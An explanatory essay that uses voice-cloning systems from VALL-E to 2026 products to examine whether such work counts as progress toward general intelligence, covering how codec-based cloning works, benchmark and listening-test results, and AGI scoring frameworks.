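# Does cloning a voice from three seconds of audio count as progress toward general intelligence?

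## What is being claimed when a voice clone is called progress toward general intelligence?

Voice cloning means producing new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A voice clone is not an AGI, but the claim that a good clone is a step toward one is harder to assess because people mean several different things by it. Two cases, three and a half years apart, show the range of meanings.

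In January 2023 a team at Microsoft presented VALL-E, a text-to-speech system, or software that reads text aloud. Given a three-second recording of a stranger, VALL-E could read new sentences in that person's voice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a modest claim for the system in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. They called it generalized "in the speaker dimension", meaning that it could handle voices its predecessors could not. The future improvements they described were limited to better speech, with more accents, more speaking styles and fewer dropped words.

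On 8 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. Wright's *The Future Is Always Listening* (2026) covered the launch for Gizmodo under a headline in which OpenAI calls the product "one step closer to a truly accessible AGI". Kundan Kumar, an OpenAI researcher, said those words during a livestreamed demonstration. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), does not use the term AGI. It promises conversation that feels as fluid as working with another person. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) describes the goal as a future in which people mainly use AI by talking to it.

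Read strictly, Kumar's word "accessible" is about how people would get access to an AGI, since Kumar went on to speak of AI conversation that feels real. It leaves open whether anyone is nearer to building one. Few listeners will have understood it that way. Wright suspected that OpenAI might be planting the idea that "true AGI" depends on a humanlike voice. Yet GPT-Live-1, the product that prompted the talk of AGI, deliberately leaves out the voice cloning achieved in 2023. OpenAI gives it a fixed set of voices and has added safeguards against imitating real people.

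### The terms involved

In this field, a model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The program makes a prediction about an example, a training algorithm compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over an enormous number of examples.

Language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn to guess the next token. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a token as roughly a word or a piece of one. For example, "unbelievable" splits into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of tokens before training. The trained model writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text so far, and choosing again. Sound can go through the same process if someone first cuts it into units from a fixed list, as the Microsoft team did.

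In-context learning means adapting to an example in the input without changing the model's weights. For VALL-E, the example is the three-second recording, and the model keeps nothing of that speaker afterwards. Engineers call this kind of cloning "zero-shot". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For voice cloning, the tasks are sentences to read in given voices, and the scores come from human listeners and from software that measures how alike two voices are.

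VALL-E is a narrow system because it does one kind of task and its users cannot use it for others. If a user types in a question, VALL-E reads it aloud rather than answering it.

The term AGI originated in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, warned that fully automated weapons production could set off an uncontrollable arms race. The paper used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The phrase did not spread from that paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and they thought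 their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) recounts that Goertzel emailed friends for ideas and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested the term, which was accepted without much enthusiasm. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues including Legg, dates Legg's suggestion to 2001.

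In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks, such as beating a chess champion. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone doing that sort of work. So the term became popular as a complaint about narrow systems like VALL-E. That makes it odd, though not necessarily wrong, to call such a system progress toward AGI. Bryson notes that some of the narrow projects later helped the field.

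Definitions of artificial general intelligence have multiplied since then. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a group that tests AI systems, gives the common one as a hypothetical system that matches or outperforms people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This section uses that definition for now.

VALL-E is behind the frontier. Its successor overtook it within eighteen months. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports speech on a par with human recordings on two standard test collections. The strongest AI systems of December 2026, by contrast, are general-purpose models that handle text, images and sound, use software tools, and work as "agents", carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical results that people had tried and failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code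 at the leading companies that develop them. They still state falsehoods with confidence, and their abilities remain uneven.

### Three different claims

Someone who calls a voice clone progress toward AGI may mean any of the following.

- The system claim: this system is more general than the ones before it.
- The method claim: the way its makers built it is general, so the same approach will work on other problems.
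- The forecast claim: the field as a whole is nearer to AGI than people had thought, so they should expect AGI sooner than they did.

Each of these claims can be true without the others, and the history of synthetic speech has examples. It is easy to infer one from another because a system that handles any voice sounds general, a general system suggests a general method, and a general method suggests that general intelligence is only a matter of time.

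The system claim can be tested against earlier voice cloning systems. Around 2018, engineers began adding a speaker encoder to text-to-speech systems. This separate network reduces a recording to a compact description of the voice, and some teams first trained it to verify speakers' identities. Wang and colleagues report that the 2018 systems could already produce good speech from three seconds of audio, but only for "in-domain" speakers, those who resembled the training data. A machine with a speaker encoder is more general than a machine with one voice, but the encoder doesn't help with writing an essay or planning a journey, and it gave nobody a reason to expect AGI sooner.

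To support the system claim, one would compare the new system with the old one on a range of tasks that their makers had not picked, without retraining either between tasks. VALL-E would improve in one respect, since it can handle more voices. It also reproduces the anger in a sample or the echo of the room without any training on speech labelled for emotion, which is a real but small increase in breadth, though it still only reads text aloud.

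GPT-Live-1 is a harder case because the product uses more than one model. When a question needs a web search or extended reasoning, the voice model passes it to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and speaks the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 does much better than the previous voice mode on GPQA, a benchmark of expert-level science questions, but GPT-5.5 was running in the background during those comparisons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, the company skipped its tests of whether the voice models could help AI improve itself because they are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking across several evaluations of intelligence. In September, OpenAI gave outside developers a similar arrangement, described in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), in which the voice model handles the conversation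 and the models and tools paired with it do the deeper reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, including its built-in tools, because a score for the bare model would not represent what people actually use. They concede that this has an awkward consequence, rather like deciding that a person has become more intelligent when handed a calculator. By their standard, GPT-Live-1 is probably a more general system than its predecessor. But the new conversational model only supplies the talking, and most of the added breadth comes from a separate model, so it would be a mistake to credit that breadth to the voice.

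The strongest argument for counting the voice clone as progress is the claim about its method. Wang and colleagues applied the approach that had worked for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, to 60,000 hours of recorded English, rather than starting from a theory of voices. That approach is to turn the material into tokens, gather as much varied data as possible, and train a model to predict. *VALL-E R* (2024) lists language models for text, images, video and sound, and describes a later system, VioLA, that combined several speech and text tasks in a single model. An approach used on so many kinds of data looks general in a way that a speaker encoder does not.

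A general method can still produce a limited system. GSLM, a 2021 speech system, also borrowed language modelling from text. The way it divided up sound discarded the speaker's identity, and when Wang and colleagues tested it, it imitated voices far worse than the conventional system they used for comparison. GSLM brought the approach to a new medium, but the result was no broader than existing systems and gave little reason to revise a forecast of AGI.

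The method claim is stronger if the same recipe works on very different material with few changes, and weaker if it keeps needing parts that make sense only for speech. Work since 2023 provides some evidence for each side. *VALL-E 2* reports stable output without the information about duration and pitch that earlier methods relied on. Other descendants, including ELLA-V and VALL-T, added components to make the output more reliable, because the plain version sometimes skipped or repeated words. Recordings also exist in vast numbers, and the next fragment of sound is always there to check a guess against. Running a company for a year offers nothing comparable, so success with speech is weak evidence that the approach works where examples are scarce and the right answer is unclear.

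The forecast claim concerns what people should believe, so it depends partly on what they believed before. It can be true even if the other two claims are false. Suppose that the smooth turn-taking of GPT-Live-1 rests on engineering useful only for conversation, and that the voice model alone is no broader than older ones. Someone who had expected natural spoken conversation with machines in 2040 would still have learned that they had misjudged the pace of progress, and might reasonably expect some other advances sooner too. How much sooner depends on whether progress in speech tends to go with progress in reasoning, which nobody can determine from the voice alone.

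A demonstration is evidence that AGI is close to the extent that it was more likely to happen if AGI is close than if it is far off. For GPT-Live-1, the difference looks small. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation, and a company with that audience would want a better voice product whether AGI were three years away or thirty.

How large an advance VALL-E seemed depended on what the listener already knew. A specialist in January 2023 knew of the 2018 systems and of AudioLM, which had generated speech by predicting sound tokens in 2022, so VALL-E was an impressive next step. It seemed like a leap to someone whose last contact with synthetic speech was a satnav. Much of that person's surprise was about advances made years earlier, so it would have been sensible to update their picture of speech technology first and only then, if at all, their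 estimate of when AGI would arrive.

A listener who heard the clone and said AGI was nearer may well have been right, but for the wrong reason. AI became far more capable, and at a far wider range of tasks, between January 2023 and December 2026. Much of that gain came from training general-purpose models to reason in steps and to use tools, and voice cloning had little to do with either.

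## How does a system copy a voice from three seconds of audio?

VALL-E treats a three-second sample as the opening of a longer recording. It predicts how that recording would continue if the same person then read the sentence the user typed. It learned to produce speech from the 60,000 hours of audiobooks in its training data, and the sample mostly determines whose voice it uses.

### From sound to codes and back

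Computers usually store sound as a list of numbers that trace the sound wave. VALL-E works with audio that has 24,000 of these numbers per second, each with 65,536 possible values. Generating three seconds of speech one number at a time would take 72,000 predictions. Wang and colleagues avoided making so many predictions by using EnCodec, an existing neural audio codec. A codec is software that compresses sound and later restores it, as MP3 software does. A neural codec learns its rules from recordings instead of relying on rules engineers wrote by hand, as MP3 does.

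EnCodec cuts sound into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes. Each code points to one of 1,024 typical patterns in a table. The first code points to the pattern closest to the frame. The second uses another table to describe what the first missed, the third describes what is still missing, and so on. The first code therefore matters most, and the eighth adds only fine detail.

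Each code picks one of 1,024 entries, which takes 10 bits because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Three seconds of speech is 225 frames, or 1,800 codes, for a total of 18,000 bits. That is a little over 2 kilobytes, about as much as a page of plain text and one sixty-fourth of the size of the uncompressed recording. VALL-E receives only these codes and a transcript of the sample as information about a new speaker.

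A request then goes through four steps.

1. Software converts the new sentence and the transcript of the sample into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, such as the "sh" in "ship". EnCodec converts the sample into codes.
2. One model predicts the first code of each new frame, in order. Each prediction takes in the phonemes, the first codes of the sample and the first codes produced so far.
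3. Another model fills in the other seven codes. It supplies the second code for every frame at once, then the third code for every frame, and so on through seven passes.
4. EnCodec's decoder turns the finished grid of codes back into sound.

For a four-second sentence, the system makes 300 predictions in sequence, then seven passes that supply 300 codes each. It divides the work this way because people speak at very different speeds, which makes it hard to know beforehand how many frames a sentence will need. Working frame by frame lets the system fit the length to the voice. Once the length is settled, it can predict all the codes in each remaining pass at once, which saves a lot of time.

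The whole procedure fits into one formula. Let x stand for the phonemes, S for the codes of the sample and C for the codes of the new speech, which has T frames:

$$p(C \mid x, S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_{t,1} \mid c_{<t,1},\, S_1,\, x) \;\times\; \prod_{j=2}^{8} p(C_j \mid C_{<j},\, S,\, x)$$

The left side is the probability of a complete grid of codes, given the text and the sample. The first product covers step 2 and multiplies the probabilities of each frame's first code, given the first codes of earlier frames, the first codes of the sample and the phonemes. The second product covers step 3. C with the subscript j means the j-th codes of all frames, and their probability depends on the layers already filled in, the full sample and the phonemes. Training adjusts the weights so that real recordings get a high probability.

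When generating speech, the first model picks each code at random, favoring more likely ones. Wang and colleagues found that searching for the most likely sequence instead could leave the model stuck in a loop. Because of the randomness, the same request gives a slightly different reading each time. When the researchers ran "I must do something about it" twice, only one version stressed "must".

### What the sample contributes

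The training data was LibriLight, 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. That is 72 million times as much audio as the three-second sample. The recordings came without transcripts, so the team transcribed them with speech-recognition software and accepted some mistakes.

Wang and colleagues trained the first model on clips of 10 to 20 seconds to predict each code from the codes before it, with no separate training in cloning. A narrator's voice stays much the same throughout a clip, so the model had to pick up the voice from the earlier codes to predict the later ones well. After training on thousands of narrators, it could continue a clip in whatever voice the clip began with. It clones a stranger's voice by continuing from the sample as if it were the beginning of a clip.

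Three seconds of speech holds perhaps ten words. Many of the language's sounds will be missing, along with any hint of how this person asks a question or pronounces "squalid". The model has to fill those gaps with patterns from its training, so it makes sense to think of the sample as picking out a point within a range of voices that the model can already produce. The range is continuous, since VALL-E could imitate people who were not among the 7,000 narrators in its training data. A more recent commercial system, Cartesia's Sonic 3, lets users mix two voices in any proportion. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a large study of how people hear cloned voices, used that feature to make thousands of blends.

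To test what the sample contributes, Wang and colleagues withheld it from the first model but still gave it to the second. They scored the results with speaker-verification software, which rates how alike two voices are on a scale from −1 to 1. Similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236, but the system read the text just as accurately, with the word error rate staying at 5.9%.

They ran a similar test on the second model, this time supplying the correct first codes. Without phonemes or a sample, 19.6% of words came out wrong. Adding the phonemes cut that to 3.0%. Adding the sample as well barely changed the error rate, but raised similarity from 0.541 to 0.732.

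The sample also helps a little with speaking, although nearly all of that ability comes from the weights. When *VALL-E 2* repeated the first experiment on the successor system, removing the sample again ruined the likeness, but it also raised the word error rate from 1.9% to 2.8%. The paper's explanation is that a sentence can be read in many ways, and the sample narrows them down.

The 72-million-fold difference matters for François Chollet's measure of intelligence, skill-acquisition efficiency, which compares a new skill with the knowledge and experience needed to gain it. The 2018 systems could already copy some speakers' voices from three seconds of audio. VALL-E did this for many more speakers, after training on hundreds of times more audio than earlier systems.

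### How good was the copy?

To check whether a clone says the right words, researchers run speech-recognition software on the output and count the mistakes. To check whether it sounds like the right person, they use speaker-verification software or ask listeners to rate the likeness from 1 to 5. To judge how natural it sounds, they ask listeners to compare two recordings and say which sounds better and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3.

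Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with real recordings and with YourTTS, the best earlier system they could find. They ran one set of tests on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and another on VCTK, which has 108 speakers with various accents.

| Test | YourTTS | VALL-E | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word errors, audiobooks | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Similarity by software, audiobooks | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
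| Similarity by listeners, audiobooks | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.5 |
| Similarity by listeners, varied accents | 3.70 | 3.81 | 4.29 |

On audiobooks, listeners rated the clone almost as similar to the speaker as another real recording of the same person. The difference of 0.12 was about the size of the margin of error. But this test was easier for the system because its training data was also audiobooks. On recordings with varied accents, the gap grew to 0.48, and the lead over YourTTS nearly disappeared. YourTTS had an advantage there because it had trained on 49 of the 60 speakers in the listening test.

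In the accent test, listeners rated VALL-E's speech as natural as real recordings, or slightly more so. The clones sounded like real people, but less like the particular people they were meant to copy. This is roughly what one would expect if the sample picks out the nearest voice in a learned range and some speakers lie near the edge of that range. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker likeness to limited coverage of accents. They attribute the good naturalness score to the short sentences in VCTK and to noise in some of the real recordings.

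These listening tests were small. Twelve people judged naturalness and six judged similarity, using one sentence from each of 40 audiobook readers and 60 VCTK speakers. That is enough to show that VALL-E beat YourTTS on audiobooks, but it is weak evidence of how the public would hear the clones.

A longer sample helped. On the accented speakers, going from three seconds to ten raised VALL-E's similarity score from 0.382 to 0.484.

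### From VALL-E 2 to the products of 2026

Microsoft's claim that VALL-E 2 had reached "human parity" in 2024 depends on the length of the sample. With three seconds from accented speakers, listeners gave the better version of the system 4.47 for similarity, the same score they gave real recordings. With ten seconds, real recordings scored 4.74 and the same version scored 4.26. Perhaps a short sample gives listeners too little to compare the clone with. On audiobooks, the clone scored higher than real recordings, 4.61 to 4.13. This can happen because listeners compared each recording with the sample, which the clone imitates directly, while a person's voice varies from one recording to the next.

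Much of the gain in accuracy came from a small change to how the system picks codes. VALL-E 2 picks from the most likely codes and switches to a fully random draw only if a code keeps repeating. This cut the word error rate on audiobooks from 3.1% to 1.5% with the same training data and weights.

By 2026, researchers were using far more data. *X-Voice* (2026) describes a model trained on 420,000 hours of speech that can make a cloned voice speak 30 languages. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, used 6.1 million hours, about a hundred times as much as VALL-E had, to train a model small enough to run on a phone. They compared it with other recent systems on more than 74,000 utterances, some of them sentences read clearly in 35 languages and others everyday recordings in 20. Similarity is scored from 0 to 100, and every system except ZONOS3-Mini also received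 a transcript of the sample.

| System | Word errors, overall | Similarity, read speech | Similarity, everyday recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 9.49% | 70.7 | 79.3 |
| Fish Audio Drama 3 | 4.74% | 82.1 | 72.5 |
| OmniVoice | 6.62% | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 6.71% | 83.4 | 77.3 |
| VoxCPM2 | 9.80% | 86.2 | 77.8 |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 10.60% | 79.5 | 69.2 |

Several clones had fewer word errors than real people, which mostly means that speech-recognition software can transcribe them more easily. On read speech, they also scored higher than real people on similarity, probably for the same reason VALL-E 2 did. On everyday recordings, none of the systems tested matched the real speakers.

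These scores also need caution because, in the last stage of training, Clark and colleagues rewarded ZONOS3-Mini using the same similarity software, and largely the same speech-recognition software, as in the final evaluation. Some of the improvement may therefore be higher scores from that software rather than better voice copying. Clark and colleagues disclose the overlap, and the effect on similarity was small, from 79.8 to 81.2 overall.

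The older standard tests have become too easy to separate the leading systems. Seed-TTS-Eval, which covers English and Chinese, is the one most often used. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports a word error rate of 1.49% on the English half. *Higgs TTS 3*, Boson AI's own description of the model called Higgs Audio v3 above, compares eleven systems on the test, and seven of them have average error rates below 2%.

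The same systems' scores differ much more on Higgs-Multilingual, Boson AI's much broader test, which covers 111 languages. Higgs TTS 3 has an average error rate of 3.61% and OmniVoice 3.63%, while Qwen3-TTS, which scored 1.30% on the English and Chinese test, has 97.09%. Clark and colleagues note that Qwen3-TTS officially supports only a limited set of languages, so this is hardly a fair comparison. But it shows how closely a cloning system's abilities follow its training data, since a system that can copy almost any voice in English may produce gibberish in Welsh.

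Boson AI built Higgs-Multilingual itself. The published results, which LMSYS's *Higgs Audio v3 TTS on SGLang-Omni* (2026) repeated in June, count only errors in words or characters, so they don't show whether the voice still sounds like the speaker in all 111 languages. The speech recognition used to count those errors is also unreliable in less common languages. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem with a widely used recogniser and uses a different one for its own 30-language test. Some of the errors in any such ranking will therefore come from the recognition software.

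Voice cloning still handles some accents poorly, though the evidence is limited. *RVCBench* (2026) breaks down the results of an earlier Higgs model by English accent. The word error rate was 8% for speakers from England, 44% for Indian speakers and 43% for Canadians, even though Canadians are not a neglected group in training data. Some accents had only one speaker, so these figures show little more than that performance is uneven.

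Commercial products need longer samples than VALL-E did. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, released in September 2026, needs 30 seconds. Constantin (2026) explains in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that it also requires a spoken statement of consent, which the system checks against the sample. ElevenLabs' Eleven v4, launched the same month, needs ten seconds, according to Rakt (2026) in *Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes*. The company's founders, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), promise in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* that a voice recorded in one language will speak more than 90 others with a native accent and still be recognisable.

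Longer samples give better copies, so a company with paying customers has good reason to ask for one. Such a request isn't a sign of decline since 2023. The number of seconds is a poor measure of progress because a system can accept three seconds of audio and produce a mediocre likeness. It takes a listening test to judge how close the copy is.

*Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports one such test, in which judges preferred Voxtral's clones to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a fast commercial model, 68.4% of the time. The figure varied by language. It was 72.9% in Arabic, for example, but 49.4% in Dutch, which is close to a tie. The test used high-quality recordings of only two well-known speakers per language, so it is weak evidence of how well either model would clone a stranger's voice from a voicemail.

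### Can people tell a clone from the real person?

A clone can sound human without sounding like the person it copies, so the two need separate tests. Listeners are bad at telling AI voices from human ones. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some spoken by people and some by AI. On average, they did worse than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional tone, all of which current systems can imitate, and they often mistook real people for machines. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Barrington and colleagues, in which participants were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The same participants judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time.

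That 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people recognise two real recordings as the same person. Tang and Groh measured this by collecting almost 125,000 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings of 100 American public figures and said whether both came from the same speaker. Cartesia's Sonic 3 made the clones from samples that averaged about twelve seconds.

Listeners answered "same person" for 69% of pairs of real recordings from the same speaker. The figure was 59% when a real recording was paired with a clone of that speaker, and 26% for real recordings of two different people matched for age, gender and type of accent. So the clones covered about three quarters of the distance between a similar stranger and the real person. Listeners rejected the real speaker 31% of the time, so the headline finding that they rejected the clone 41% of the time is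 weaker evidence of failure than it first appears.

The clones varied a lot around this average. For about a quarter of them, most listeners thought they were hearing a different person. Some of that is chance, because each clone had only about ten judgements. The ten most active listeners also supplied 30% of all the answers. In nearly four fifths of cases, the listener could not name the speaker. Other research has found that people match familiar voices more accurately, so a clone that convinces strangers may do worse with the speaker's family.

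Tang and Groh also tested how closely speech software matches people's perception of voices. Of the eleven models they tested, the best accounted for 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' answers. Published similarity scores, including most of those above, come from software of this general kind. The scores are useful for ranking systems that are far apart, but listeners may not hear a difference of a point or two.

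### Was the 2023 prediction right?

In 2023 Wang and colleagues predicted that voice cloning could be "almost solved through our approach with model and data scale-up". Nearly four years later, it is almost solved for short, clear sentences in widely spoken languages, played to people who don't know the speaker. It is further from solved for everyday recordings, for some accents and probably for listeners who know the voice well.

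More data helped, though variety seems to have mattered more than volume. VALL-E 2 did nearly as well on audiobooks with 10,000 hours of training data as with 50,000. On varied accents, however, its output kept sounding more like the speaker as the data grew, which *VALL-E 2* attributes to the greater diversity of voices. Expanding from one language to dozens required recordings in those languages.

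The case for larger models is weaker. Judging by its published dimensions, VALL-E has about 300 million weights. The most accurate system in Clark and colleagues' comparison, Fish Audio Drama 3, has 35 billion, which fits the prediction. But OmniVoice, with 600 million, copied voices better than several models more than ten times its size. ZONOS3-Mini has 886 million weights and uses only about 100 million of them for each step, although its codec has another 2 billion.

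VALL-E's approach has only partly lasted. Modern systems still predict codes from a neural codec, as VALL-E did, or use closely related methods. But VALL-E was promoted partly for working without a speaker encoder, and speaker encoders have since returned. Confucius4-TTS has one. ZONOS3-Mini can work either from the sample's codes, as VALL-E does, or from a speaker encoder's summary of 192 numbers. On everyday recordings, the summary scored 77.3 for similarity and the codes scored 58.1. The scoring software is itself a kind of speaker encoder, which may inflate the summary's score, and the codes preserve rhythm and background sound that the summary drops. Even so, the gap is large, and the return of speaker encoders weakens the case for treating VALL-E as proof that a general method with enough data makes specialised parts unnecessary.

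## How much of general intelligence is a voice or a picture?

Suppose a system could copy anyone's voice perfectly from three seconds of audio, in any accent or language. We couldn't work out how much of an AGI that would be from the definition used so far, AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, because it doesn't list the tasks. Researchers have tried to list them, or to find a measure that needs no list, and they disagree about whether a voice or a picture counts for a little or for nothing.

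### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact answer. It defines an AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as that of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

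Voice is one part of auditory processing and is worth 3% of the total. Visual generation, which is part of visual processing, is also worth 3%. Its sample tasks include a picture of a golden retriever in a park, a diagram of photosynthesis and a short video of someone typing.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% overall, including two points for voice and two for visual generation. Perfect scores on both would have raised the total to 59%. Its predecessor, GPT-4, scored 27% overall and zero on both, so voice and visual generation account for four of the 30 points between the two models, compared with six for mathematics and seven for reasoning. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so the 57% is out of date, but voice still carries little weight in the total.

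Even 3% overstates what a voice clone would earn. The voice item tests whether speech sounds natural and whether conversation flows without long delays or interruptions. One sample task is to say "Wait, you mean the tickets were free this whole time?" Any voice is acceptable, so sounding like a particular person earns no credit. VALL-E could get credit for natural speech but none for conversation. GPT-Live-1 fits the item much better because it takes turns smoothly, even though it has a fixed set of voices.

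The ability closest to voice cloning is holding sounds in mind, which is part of working memory and counts for 2%. A system might have to remember several voices and answer questions about them, or repeat a sentence in a deeper voice. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability. VALL-E reproduces the voice from a sample in new speech, but it can't answer a question about that voice or follow an instruction to deepen it.

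Leaving out imitation is reasonable on this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to include abilities that well-educated people frequently have, and very few people can do a convincing impression of a stranger after hearing them for three seconds.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott sorted GPT-5's weaknesses by the size of the advance needed to fix them. They expected ordinary engineering to fix its weaknesses in audio. The startup Sesame AI already had better voice models than the largest AI companies, which suggested that those companies had given audio a low priority. They thought only long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, needed a breakthrough.

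Khoja and Hiscott advise judging the distance to AGI by what models still lack. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A better voice would have done little to change those odds, since Khoja had already assumed one in the forecast.

### What a total hides

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they say other weightings could be reasonable. The choice of weights makes little difference for voices and pictures, though. If sight and hearing counted for 20% each and the other eight abilities for 7.5% each, GPT-5 would score 55%, and perfecting its voice and pictures would raise that to 59%.

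The way the scores are combined matters more. Adding up ten abilities worth 10% each is the same as taking their average. With each ability marked out of 100, in the order listed above, GPT-5's average is:

$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10} = 57$$

The zero is for storing long-term memories, and nothing in the total reveals it. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, treats it very differently:

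$$(90\times100\times100\times70\times40\times0\times40\times40\times60\times30)^{1/10} = 0$$

The table shows how both measures respond to some imagined improvements.

| GPT-5's scores | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 57% | 0% |
| Perfect voice and pictures | 59% | 0% |
| Memory storage raised to 10% | 58% | 48.5% |
| Memory storage at 10%, perfect voice and pictures | 60% | 50.4% |
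| Memory storage raised to 20% | 59% | 52.0% |

Perfecting voice and pictures would increase the arithmetic mean as much as raising memory storage from zero to 20%. It would not increase the geometric mean at all until the system has some memory, and would add less than two points after that.

The geometric mean has its own problems. It gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score of zero, although GPT-5 is plainly more capable. It is also very sensitive to low marks, so if a grader gave GPT-5 1% for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump from zero to 38.6%. That is a large change for one mark to cause, especially since the framework lets people grade systems themselves and reach different scores.

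Which measure is better depends on how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which developers use one of a model's abilities to cover for a weakness in another. For example, programmers feed a model an entire codebase in its input because it can't remember the code from yesterday. This works well enough that an overall score of zero seems too low, but it is expensive and, they argue, breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, so the average seems too high.

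Voice cloning relies on a small version of the same workaround. VALL-E needs the sample every time it imitates a voice, but a product can save the recording and supply it automatically. A person who had learned an impression could still do it a week later without hearing the voice again.

### Profiles instead of totals

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Researchers call GPT-5's profile jagged because its abilities are far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the writer Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The phrase is a contradiction under the Hendrycks definition, which requires an AGI to get full marks on every score, but it is a useful description of a system that can do original research and still fail at easier things.

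Google DeepMind has moved towards profiles too. Its 2023 Levels of AGI framework rates a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A superb voice-cloning system would rate very high on performance but very low on range. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues divided that range into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

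Burnell and colleagues class speech as generation, along with writing, moving a body and operating a computer. They treat generation as execution, at least partly separate from deciding what to produce. A voice clone is almost pure execution because the user supplies the words. The framework divides speech into clarity, grammar, word choice, emotional expression, and control of rhythm and intonation. VALL-E speaks clearly and takes its emotion from the sample. It leaves grammar and word choice to the user, and it hardly controls its intonation, since the word it stresses varies at random. The framework doesn't list copying a particular voice as part of speech, although it includes recognising who is speaking under perception.

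Pictures count for less than voices. Burnell and colleagues list native image generation among the capabilities that AI systems have and humans lack, along with sensing distance with lasers. People can draw, but only by moving their hands. Burnell and colleagues leave how to count such abilities to future versions of their framework. A perfect picture generator therefore earns 3% on one list of ten abilities and has no place yet on theirs, which was published five months later.

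The evaluation has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should each target one ability, vary in difficulty and format, pass an independent check and stay secret so that no system can train on them. Then a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these adults the system beats in each faculty. They plot the ten results side by side, without a total.

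A voice cloner would rank near the bottom in almost every faculty. It might beat most people at clear speech, but its rank in generation would also depend on writing and using a computer, neither of which it can do. Burnell and colleagues expect any system below the human median in even one faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks.

They also say that a system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats at memory are not all the same people it beats at reasoning. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would fall below the median in every one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but still less than half. Most people would therefore do better in at least one faculty than a system that scored at the median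 in all ten.

Burnell and colleagues have not yet profiled any real system. The three profiles they published are hypothetical, and they say good tests are still missing for much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues scored real systems, but without the large human comparison group that DeepMind's method requires.

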